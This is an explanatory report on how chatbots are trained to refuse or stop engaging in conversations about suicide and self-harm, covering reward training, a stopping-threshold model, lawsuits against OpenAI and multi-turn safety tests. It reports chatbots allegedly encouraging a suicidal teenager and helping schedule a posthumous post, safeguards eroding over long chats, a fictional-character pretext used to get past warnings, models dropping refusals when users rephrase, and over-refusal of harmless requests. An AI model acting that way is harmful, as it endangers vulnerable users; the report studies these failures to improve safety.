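# Teaching chatbots when to stop engaging with sensitive content

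## What it means for a chatbot to stop, and how refusal is trained

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing, then trains it further to answer messages. People use it for homework and tax forms, and they also talk to it about their grief, illnesses and thoughts of suicide. Developers have for years trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Conversations about painful subjects are harder to handle because they can begin safely and gradually reach a point where the replies no longer help the user, or begin to do harm, even though no message looks much worse than the one before.

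In an invented conversation of ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply, a woman begins by writing that she has not been sleeping. At turn 2 she describes the nights, and at turn 3 she asks about the side effects of the tablets her doctor prescribed. At turn 4 she mentions that her brother died in the spring. At turn 5 she asks what the last days of his illness were probably like and gets a careful answer. She replies at turn 6 that she hadn't wanted to know quite so much. At turn 7 she writes that some nights she would be glad not to wake up. At turn 8 she asks how many of the tablets would be dangerous, and the chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line. At turn 9 she says she doesn't want to talk to anyone else and asks about the tablets again, this time for a character in a story. At turn 10 she asks once more, angrily.

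People use "stopping" to mean several things that could happen here. At turn 7 the chatbot could escalate, which means moving from ordinary talk to a safety response. It would ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself and point her to people who can help. This is hardly stopping, since it adds to the conversation and removes only the ordinary tone. At turn 8 the chatbot could refuse to give the number but continue the conversation. At turn 9 it could disengage from the subject of the tablets, telling her that it won't discuss doses again in this conversation, even in a story, but will gladly keep talking about her brother. At turn 10 the system could end the conversation, after which she could send nothing more in that chat.

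The onset turn is the first turn at which the chatbot should have handled the conversation differently. Most readers would probably put it at turn 7, though a clinician with the whole transcript might have wanted a gentle question at turn 4, since both the tablets and the bereavement had come up by then. A missed stop is continuing past the onset turn. A false stop is stopping when continuing would have done no harm. Stopping at turn 3 would very likely have been a false stop, since people ask about the side effects of sleeping tablets every day.

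### Policy, safety and tolerance

At turn 8, the conversation reaches a limit set by the developer's content policy, a written account of what the model may and may not produce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm "root" authority, so neither businesses building on the model nor users can switch it off. A policy may also vary with the user. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

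The user's safety is a separate limit from the content policy, and a conversation can cross one without crossing the other. Someone who asks for an explicit story about two strangers on a train runs into the policy but is in no danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that he is invincible and can drive round the clock. He has requested nothing forbidden, but OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT might respond with friendly curiosity and so reinforce the idea. One reason people confuse the two limits is that developers try to write judgements about safety into their policies. In one Model Spec example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. "Any hardware store" is a true and harmless answer to the question as worded, but OpenAI classes it as a violation because it ignores what the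 rest of the message suggests.

Turn 6 involves neither limit. The answer about the brother's last days was accurate, permitted and safe, but it was more than she wanted. Tolerance is how much of a painful subject a particular user can or wants to take at a given time. Only the user can say how much that is, and it may be different next week. A chatbot that mistakes tolerance for a safety limit will give a crisis line to someone who only wanted to change the subject. It is worse to make the opposite mistake and treat "I don't want to talk to anyone else" at turn 9 as an ordinary preference, because the chatbot will then drop the subject of outside help.

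### How developers teach a model to refuse

Chatbots learn to refuse through the same training that shapes the rest of their behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this training, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 from a model that merely continued text into one that followed instructions.

The developer first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and the resulting set covered some 13,000 prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to make the contractor's answer to each prompt more probable. To teach refusal this way, the developer includes dangerous requests among the prompts and pairs them with polite refusals. The research institute Ai2 built a public set of this kind. Its paper *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) counts a range of replies as noncompliance, from "I cannot assist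 with this" to an ordinary answer with a disclaimer about possible errors.

Next came preferences. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply y₁ and a less preferred reply y₂, and on these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt x and a reply y and returns one number, r(x, y). Training makes the following loss small:

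−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred reply two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little, but if it scores that reply two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. The contractors agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, so the reward model's score reflects somewhat inconsistent human judgements.

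Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where fine-tuning left it. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, refusals score higher and the chatbot produces more of them. (The 2022 researchers themselves put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and left the difficult design decisions to later work.)

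The usual side effect of refusal training is that the model refuses too much. It may reject "How to break into the car detailing business?" because it resembles a question about breaking into cars. Ai2 countered this with a set of harmless questions that look like harmful ones, and found that preference training on them reduced mistaken refusals further than supervised fine-tuning alone had.

A deeper trouble is that refusal training asks for a yes or a no. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show what this did to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They put two differently worded prompts to it, both seeking the same technical details for igniting a firework composition at a distance. It answered one in full and flatly refused the other. Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is the safe completion: a reply trained to help as far as safety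 limits allow, leaving out the harmful part. During fine-tuning the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. During reinforcement learning each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

As an invented example, suppose the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). A full answer to a borderline request might be very helpful (h = 0.9) but seriously violate policy (s = 0.1), so it gets a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal is perfectly safe (s = 1) but nearly useless (h = 0.1), so it gets 0.10. General guidance without the dangerous detail (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.60, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

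The evidence for safe completion is fairly good within its range. Yuan and colleagues' cleaner comparison was between two models that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Automatic grading, however, showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help. The results are also broken down into illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive-information content, and none of these categories covers the conversation with the sleepless woman. For conversations like hers, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls "taxonomies", and uses them to teach the model. They describe the properties of sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired behaviour in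 them.

### The unit of training is a reply

The reinforcement-learning set-up in the 2022 work is a "bandit environment", named after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout. The environment presents a prompt, takes a reply, issues a reward and "ends the episode". Three years later, safe-completion training was similar in that both of its scores depend on the prompt and the assistant's final response.

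Training on single replies can still take earlier turns into account, because a prompt can contain the whole conversation so far. A developer can train on turn 8 with the seven earlier turns included. But the reward leaves out everything that happens after the reply. If the full answer at turn 5 helped lead the woman to turn 7, it still earned its reward, and a shorter, kinder answer would have earned nothing extra for preventing that outcome. Unconnected prompts also don't teach a model that the right handling changed between turns 6 and 7 of the same conversation. That requires labeling the same conversation at several points, and such training data are uncommon. Even *TRACE* (2026), a method designed for safety over many turns, learns from pairs of replies to single requests, although its survey of earlier work mentions a set of multi-turn safety conversations that others have trained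 on. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that safety learned on single turns does not reliably carry over to longer exchanges.

Ending a reply is different from ending a conversation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training teaches them to produce a special marker when an answer is complete. The corresponding field in OpenAI's message format is a true-or-false value called "end_turn", which means that the assistant is ready to "yield control back to the application". The user can then type again, so a model that produced the marker sooner would give shorter answers but would not leave the conversation. For a model to close a chat, the application has to supply a separate action, and somebody has to decide when the model may use it.

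OpenAI tells its models that in discussions of mental health they "should never change or quit the conversation". One of its examples of a violation is a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable with the topic and suggests another. In the terms used above, the rule forbids disengagement and ending but allows refusal and escalation. It has less authority than the ban on enabling self-harm, since businesses and users can override it, and OpenAI admits that the models it has deployed do not yet fully follow the document that contains it.

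An October 2026 audit suggests that chatbots differ widely in how they behave after their first reply. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the first reply recommended outside help. The simulated user then declined that help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help the first time the user declined, persisting through an average of 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 out of ten.

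Despite its persistence, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they had asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining. So a chatbot can do one part of escalation, asking about risk or pointing to human help, without doing the other. At turn 9, a trained volunteer would find out what stands in the way of getting help. The chatbots rarely did this, asking in only 173 of the 8,818 replies in which they urged outside help.

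The models' first replies were uniform and their later ones varied widely, as one would expect if developers had trained the first replies but not the later ones. The audit can't establish this, because Nepal and colleagues couldn't see how any of the models were trained, used one scripted user with no personal history, and accessed the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

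### Where to put the threshold

Suppose now that a developer does want to teach a stopping point. Decision theory supplies a simple rule. Let p be the probability that continuing will do harm, a number that a system might estimate as a risk score. Let L be the cost of a missed stop and F the cost of a false stop. Continuing costs L in the harmful case and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pL. Stopping costs F when continuing would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Stopping is the better choice when

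pL > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + L).

The fraction on the right is the threshold at which the system should stop. If a missed stop is nineteen times as bad as a false one (L = 19 and F = 1), the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. At that threshold, the system should stop even though 95 in 100 such conversations would have gone well.

That sounds cautious, and for a request about explosives it is. The trouble is an assumption that stopping costs nothing when the danger is real. A woman who has just written that she would be glad not to wake up, and who finds the chat closed, has lost something, and she is still in danger. Call this cost A, for abandonment, and let it cover whatever harm remains after the stop, including what she may look up elsewhere. Stopping now costs (1 − p)F + pA, and the condition becomes

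pL > (1 − p)F + pA, or p > F/(F + L − A), provided that A is less than L.

With A = 10 the threshold doubles to 0.10. The rise is gentle at first and then very steep:

| Cost of abandonment, A | Threshold, with F = 1 and L = 19 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 1.00 |

If A is at least L, stopping is never right, however sure the system is. Even at p = 1, when harm is certain either way, the choice depends only on which harm is smaller. A developer that forbids its models ever to quit a conversation about mental health is acting as if A were at least L.

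Nobody has measured whether abrupt refusals harm distressed users. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coin the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for the damage done when a safety rule cuts off a distressed user. They draw on psychotherapy, where a therapist who ends treatment suddenly and without transition violates professional ethics by abandoning the client. They offer the argument as a concept and a hypothesis, illustrated by one anonymous social-media post. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, also reports that users felt abandoned or disoriented when high-risk conversations ended abruptly, but it cites only one study.

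The parallel with therapy is questionable, as Ni and Yang partly acknowledge, because a chatbot has no shared goals with the user and no professional accountability. Arguably, a person who relies on a chatbot in place of people is also already being harmed, and Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots quickest to drop outside help were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. I can't reliably put a number on A, but it seems to be largest for people who have nobody else to talk to, so it is most important not to misjudge them.

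F is not negligible either. The nineteen people interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing*, all of whom used generative AI to work on their mental health, described an emotional sanctuary, better moods and less anxiety, and some said it had changed their lives. They were existing, mostly satisfied users, so we can't infer from the interviews how much a typical user would lose from a false stop, only that some would lose a good deal.

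The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p, the probability of harm, which starts very low. Ni and Yang quote an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. Even if that whole share were the starting probability of harm, which is a high estimate, the conversation would have to multiply the odds about 35 times to reach a threshold of 0.05, and about 74 times to reach 0.10. The remark at turn 7 might raise the odds that much, but a remark about bad sleep won't. The simple rule also ignores that the system chooses again at every turn, so waiting for one more message risks only the harm that one more turn can do.

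The rule can give different answers for different kinds of stopping, because A depends on what the system does and how. Ni and Yang propose a gradual procedure, still untested: explain the limits before any crisis, acknowledge the distress, give the reason for the restriction in plain words, offer at least two safe ways forward and help with the next step. If this lowered A from 10 to 4, the threshold would fall from 0.10 to about 0.06, and the chatbot could act sooner. Suppose that at turn 10 the risk is 0.3, and that A is 18 for closing the chat on the woman but 4 for refusing to discuss tablets any further while staying with her. With F and L as before, the system should stop discussing tablets and leave the chat open.

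## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

A rule that a chatbot should never quit a conversation about suicide helps users only if the chatbot's later replies are safe. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's replies can become less safe as a conversation gets longer. It published the admission on the day a Californian couple sued the company over their son's death.

### The Raine lawsuit

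Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) sets out their complaint, which draws on Adam's chat logs. The parents allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him dependent on it by agreeing with him, drew him away from his family, and gave him instructions and encouragement. They claim wrongful death, negligence, deceptive business practices and a defective product without proper warnings.

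In one logged exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested that their chat be the first place where someone really saw him. A reply directing him to his parents would have been consistent with his stated wish for someone to intervene.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. If OpenAI had set the chatbot to respond differently above a 90% threshold, 23 messages would have crossed it, and 181 would have crossed a 50% threshold.

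These confidence scores came from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and estimated how likely a message was to be about self-harm. They should not be read as the probability p in the stopping rule, because a school essay on Sylvia Plath might score very high even if its writer is in no danger. The weekly count is harder to explain this way, since a pupil would write such an essay only once.

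The parents argue, in part, that OpenAI should have ended the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that the company blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for talk of self-harm. They also allege that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed protocols that automatically ended a conversation when monitoring detected suicidal thoughts or planning. The copyright comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have built such a block. It is weaker evidence that a block was the right response, since abandoning a suicidal boy could do far more harm than refusing someone the text of a novel.

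OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, including from another AI system, and had got past the chatbot's warnings by saying that he was "building a character". The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the filing's main legal argument, that the harm was due at least in part to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

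The hundred referrals and the 377 flags could both be accurate counts from the same logs. If so, ChatGPT kept pointing to help, which is one part of escalation, while the conversations got worse. It should have been clear well before the hundredth referral that referrals weren't working. The sleepless woman tries the same fictional-character pretext at turn 9, and whether a chatbot should accept it depends on what the user wrote earlier. Neither set of figures can show whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

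No court had ruled on that by 3 February 2026, when Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a trial judge took over. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that such an order doesn't address the merits. An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached the merits.

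By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The distinction matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody proves that it was careless. If the families win that point, a failure to stop engaging could count as a design defect.

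Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI's claims since August 2025 are unusually detailed and are the main public evidence on whether its safeguards now work in long conversations.

### Two weaknesses that OpenAI admitted

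ChatGPT had several layers of protection by the time the Raines sued. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with sympathy. It also trained them to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Classifiers checked replies and blocked those that went against the training. ChatGPT also suggested breaks during very long sessions.

In its statement of 26 August, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over long ones. Its example is a chatbot that correctly gives a suicide hotline when the user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. The admission deserves some trust because a company facing a wrongful-death suit has no obvious reason to invent such a weakness. OpenAI didn't say how often the safeguards fail, after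 how many turns, or why. Experimenters have since looked for the cause.

Over months of use, the model can change as well as the length of the conversation. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, aged 19, and his parents are also suing OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, then began answering them after the company launched GPT-4o in 2024. If they are right, ChatGPT stopped refusing because OpenAI replaced the model. A test that only lengthens a conversation with one model would not detect that failure.

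OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company was adjusting the thresholds. This failure doesn't depend on the length of the conversation and could happen in the first turn.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system blocks replies with a severity score of 0.8 or more, but gives 0.6 to a reply that a clinician would score at 0.85. OpenAI could block that reply by lowering the threshold to 0.55, but this would also block every harmless reply that scores between 0.55 and 0.8. If the classifier scores all replies too low by the same amount, lowering the threshold corrects the error. If it scores only certain kinds too low, such as dangerous replies in a gentle tone, a threshold low enough to catch them will also block many harmless replies, so the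 classifier needs retraining.

This kind of block is a refusal imposed by a second system, which hides the first system's reply from the user but lets the conversation continue. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected users planning to harm others. It described no such review for users at risk of harming themselves and, citing their privacy, did not refer those cases to the police.

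### The October 2025 retraining

Two months later, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work, which covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each subject, OpenAI wrote one of the guides, or taxonomies, mentioned above, had outside experts review the definitions, trained the model to give the desired replies, and used the same guides to score the result.

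More than 170 clinicians took part, some writing ideal replies and others rating replies from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. The effort was large compared with the preference training described above, in which about 40 contractors with no particular medical knowledge wrote the example answers.

OpenAI also changed which model replies. A router, a program that picks a model for each message, checks for signs of acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), it sends sensitive parts of a conversation to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If the user has chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic model selection, the message goes to GPT-5 Instant so that help comes faster. In effect, one model stops and another takes over in the same chat.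 This avoids abandoning the user, but it works only if the router detects the distress.

An automatic grader judged that 91% of the new model's replies showed the desired behaviour in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so neither figure reflects ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the desired behaviour dropped by 65% in live traffic. The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

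| Subject | Compliance before | Compliance after | Fall in failures, automatic grader | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns of percentages and the last come from OpenAI, and the other is calculated from the first two. For example, a rise from 77% to 91% means failures fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. Self-harm had the highest starting percentage, as expected, since OpenAI's earlier work had concentrated on it.

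The clinicians' ratings showed much smaller improvements in psychosis and reliance than the automatic grader's scores did. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already reported to be worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies, so the improvements they found should if anything have been larger. The two tests may have used different conversations, which could explain the gap. It could also be that the grader applies the same taxonomies OpenAI used in training, so it measures how well the model learned the guide, while clinicians can dislike a reply that follows the guide perfectly. The clinicians' figures are probably more reliable.

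The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The contractors who ranked ordinary replies for GPT-3 agreed about 73% of the time, so expertise doesn't seem to have made the judgement much easier. Anyone training a model on onset turns should expect at least as much disagreement, because clinicians would have the harder task of choosing at which of many turns the handling should have changed.

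For long conversations, OpenAI built a new test from realistic scenarios involving requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, again selected for likely failure. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability", but it isn't clear whether that figure counts replies or whole conversations. A failure in one conversation in twenty would be a good result on such a hard test. But if one reply in twenty fails, and failures are independent, only 36% of 20-turn conversations would have no failures (0.95^20). Real failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so at that rate the true share would be higher than 36%, though well below 95%.

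### How many people this concerns

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

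The lawyers who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the cases cited OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. 0.15% of that many users is just over a million people a week, so even a very low failure rate would leave thousands of dangerous conversations.

The same low percentage makes these people hard to pick out. Among a million users, 1,500 would show the signs. A detector that flagged 95% of the risky cases (its sensitivity) and left 99% of the safe ones unflagged (its specificity) would catch 1,425 of the 1,500. It would also flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so about seven of every eight flags would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

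With such a detector, closing the chat for everyone flagged would wrongly cut off 9,985 people to reach 1,425, many of whom would be worse off as a result. Gently asking how the person is doing would do little harm to those flagged by mistake. This is a strong practical reason for a developer to prefer mild responses that it can use often.

### Warning signs that build up

One of the newer lawsuits against OpenAI concerns chats that took place after the retraining. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account, which no court has tested yet. Habib had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he asked it about Stoicism, and his parents allege that over three months the conversations moved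 towards nihilism and a troubling treatment of suicide. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. On the night he died, they say, it helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

OpenAI has answered some other suits by saying that the model involved is no longer available. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the company withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February. That was about six weeks before the exchange of 30 March. One case can't show how often the newer models fail, since even a very low failure rate will lead to tragedies among a million people a week. But this case illustrates a different kind of failure from the one in OpenAI's 95% test. Scheduling a post is an ordinary request, and if the parents' account is right, only what Mathias had written earlier made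 it alarming.

Three weeks after his death, OpenAI announced a change aimed at requests of this kind. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the company had trained the model to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation and to interpret later requests in light of them. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In this report's terms, OpenAI was training the model to find the onset turn even when the message there looks harmless.

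The other new element was the safety summary, a short factual note about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Suppose the sleepless woman writes on Monday that some nights she would be glad not to wake up, and on Thursday opens a new chat and asks only about her tablets. Without a note, Thursday's question looks like the one at turn 3. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for a serious safety concern, and says they aren't a general memory of the user. Mental health experts advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should cover, and how long the model should consider it.

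The announcement doesn't specify how many days a summary is kept. The length matters a good deal. Mathias Habib died 23 days after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and a summary that expired after a week would have been gone by then. But a mistaken summary also does more damage the longer it lasts. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for errors, and an error in a summary remains after the chat that produced it ends. If a summary attributed a character's plans to the novelist who wrote them, ChatGPT could respond cautiously in her chats about other things without explaining why.

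OpenAI checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But cases where ChatGPT wrongly stops engaging would mostly affect people with good reason to discuss death, such as nurses and the recently bereaved, and would barely change an average over ordinary conversations.

### What the reported gains leave out

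OpenAI reports that in long single conversations, the model improved by 50% at giving the intended safe reply in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate chats, the company reports gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates.

If the 50% is a relative gain, readers can't tell from it how often the model in the app still fails. A model that used to give the safe reply in 20% of the test conversations would now give it in 30% and fail in the other 70%. If it started at 60%, it would now reach 90% and fail in only 10%.

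The rate of safe replies can't exceed 100%, so if the 50% gain was relative, the old rate was at most two-thirds. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most half. Either way, the model without the update failed in at least a third of these self-harm conversations. The 16% gain for harm to others sets a much looser limit, since the old rate could have been anything up to about 86%.

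The failure rate of at least a third in the May test contrasts with the reliability of over 95% that OpenAI had claimed for long conversations in October, less than seven months earlier. The models had changed in between, and the tests measured different things. The simulated users in October asked for instructions outright, while the May test used conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. A model can be very good at refusing an open request at turn 80 and still miss what an innocent-looking request means, so the October figure shouldn't reassure anyone about conversations where the risk emerges gradually.

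Outsiders can test only part of this. The October 2026 audit described above didn't go through the consumer apps, so it could show how a model had learned to reply, but not how a router, a blocking classifier or a summary from the previous week would have changed the replies. To check the May figures, outsiders would have to use the app itself, with the same accounts over many days.

### Staying and bringing in other people

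In all these updates, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to danger by staying in the conversation. The May announcement lists de-escalating, refusing harmful details and redirecting the user towards something safer, none of which closes the chat. In one of the sample replies OpenAI published in October 2025, ChatGPT answers a frightened user who believes that aircraft are putting thoughts into his head. It tells him that nothing can do that, offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests contacting a doctor or a friend, and gives a crisis number. Then it offers to keep talking and asks which part frightens him most.

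A counsellor might well end on the same question, but the Raines' side also criticises ChatGPT for asking follow-up questions. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, objects that ChatGPT kept prompting Adam with them and did not disengage while the flags multiplied. A closing question keeps a person in crisis company, but it also lengthens the conversation, and OpenAI itself says its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. Staying is the better policy only while the later replies remain safe. The best argument for making it possible to end the chat, even for a developer that would almost never do so, is that ending it doesn't depend on the safety of later replies.

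OpenAI can also bring in another person while the chat stays open. By October 2025 parents could link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI might notify them if its systems and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls. For a boy who wanted someone in his family to find out and stop him, a message to his parents might have done more than another referral or a closed chat. But teenagers must agree to the link, so OpenAI can't notify the parents of those who refuse, and the feature doesn't cover adults.

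## Experiments on how many turns refusals and boundaries last

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations but gave no figures. Two experiments from 2026 measured the problem in models from several companies. One simulated users who kept asking for medicines after saying that they meant to treat themselves, and the other simulated patients who mostly wanted comfort.

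### Asking again after a refusal

Suppose a man describes a worsening infection, says he will treat it himself, and asks which drug to take. A careful chatbot declines to name one and tells him to see a doctor. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested how long such a refusal lasts.

The researchers used 500 invented cases, including dental abscesses, infected wounds and fevers in infants. All the cases were serious, a fifth were life-threatening, and two physicians reviewed every one. Each conversation had three turns. At turn 1 the user declared a plan to self-treat and asked for guidance on medicines. At turns 2 and 3 the user pursued the same aim in different words, without dropping the plan or saying that a doctor was now treating the illness. The researchers fixed all three messages in advance, so the user never adapted to a model's weaknesses. They tested eight models on all 500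 cases, for a total of 4,000 conversations.

GPT-4o then labelled each reply in light of the conversation so far. A "safe" reply refused, explained the risks or directed the user to professional care. A "leaky" reply disclosed relevant facts about medicines but nothing the user could act on. An "unsafe" reply gave the user a drug, a dose, a substitute or a way to obtain one, and it counted as unsafe even if it included a warning. This rule is strict, but it suits a user who has already said what he will do with the answer.

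The onset turn in these conversations is turn 1, because the user declares the plan in the first message. The chatbot needs to disengage from one subject, so that its refusal at turn 1 still holds at turns 2 and 3, but it doesn't need to end the chat.

In 71.6% of the conversations, at least one reply was unsafe, but some of those conversations began with an unsafe reply. The 2,915 that began with a safe reply are a better measure of how long refusals last. Of these, 1,789 (61.4%) later turned unsafe.

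| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 | Safe starts that later failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
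| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |

A model's first replies imperfectly predict its later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini but was worse at maintaining its refusals, and it eventually abandoned nearly all of them.

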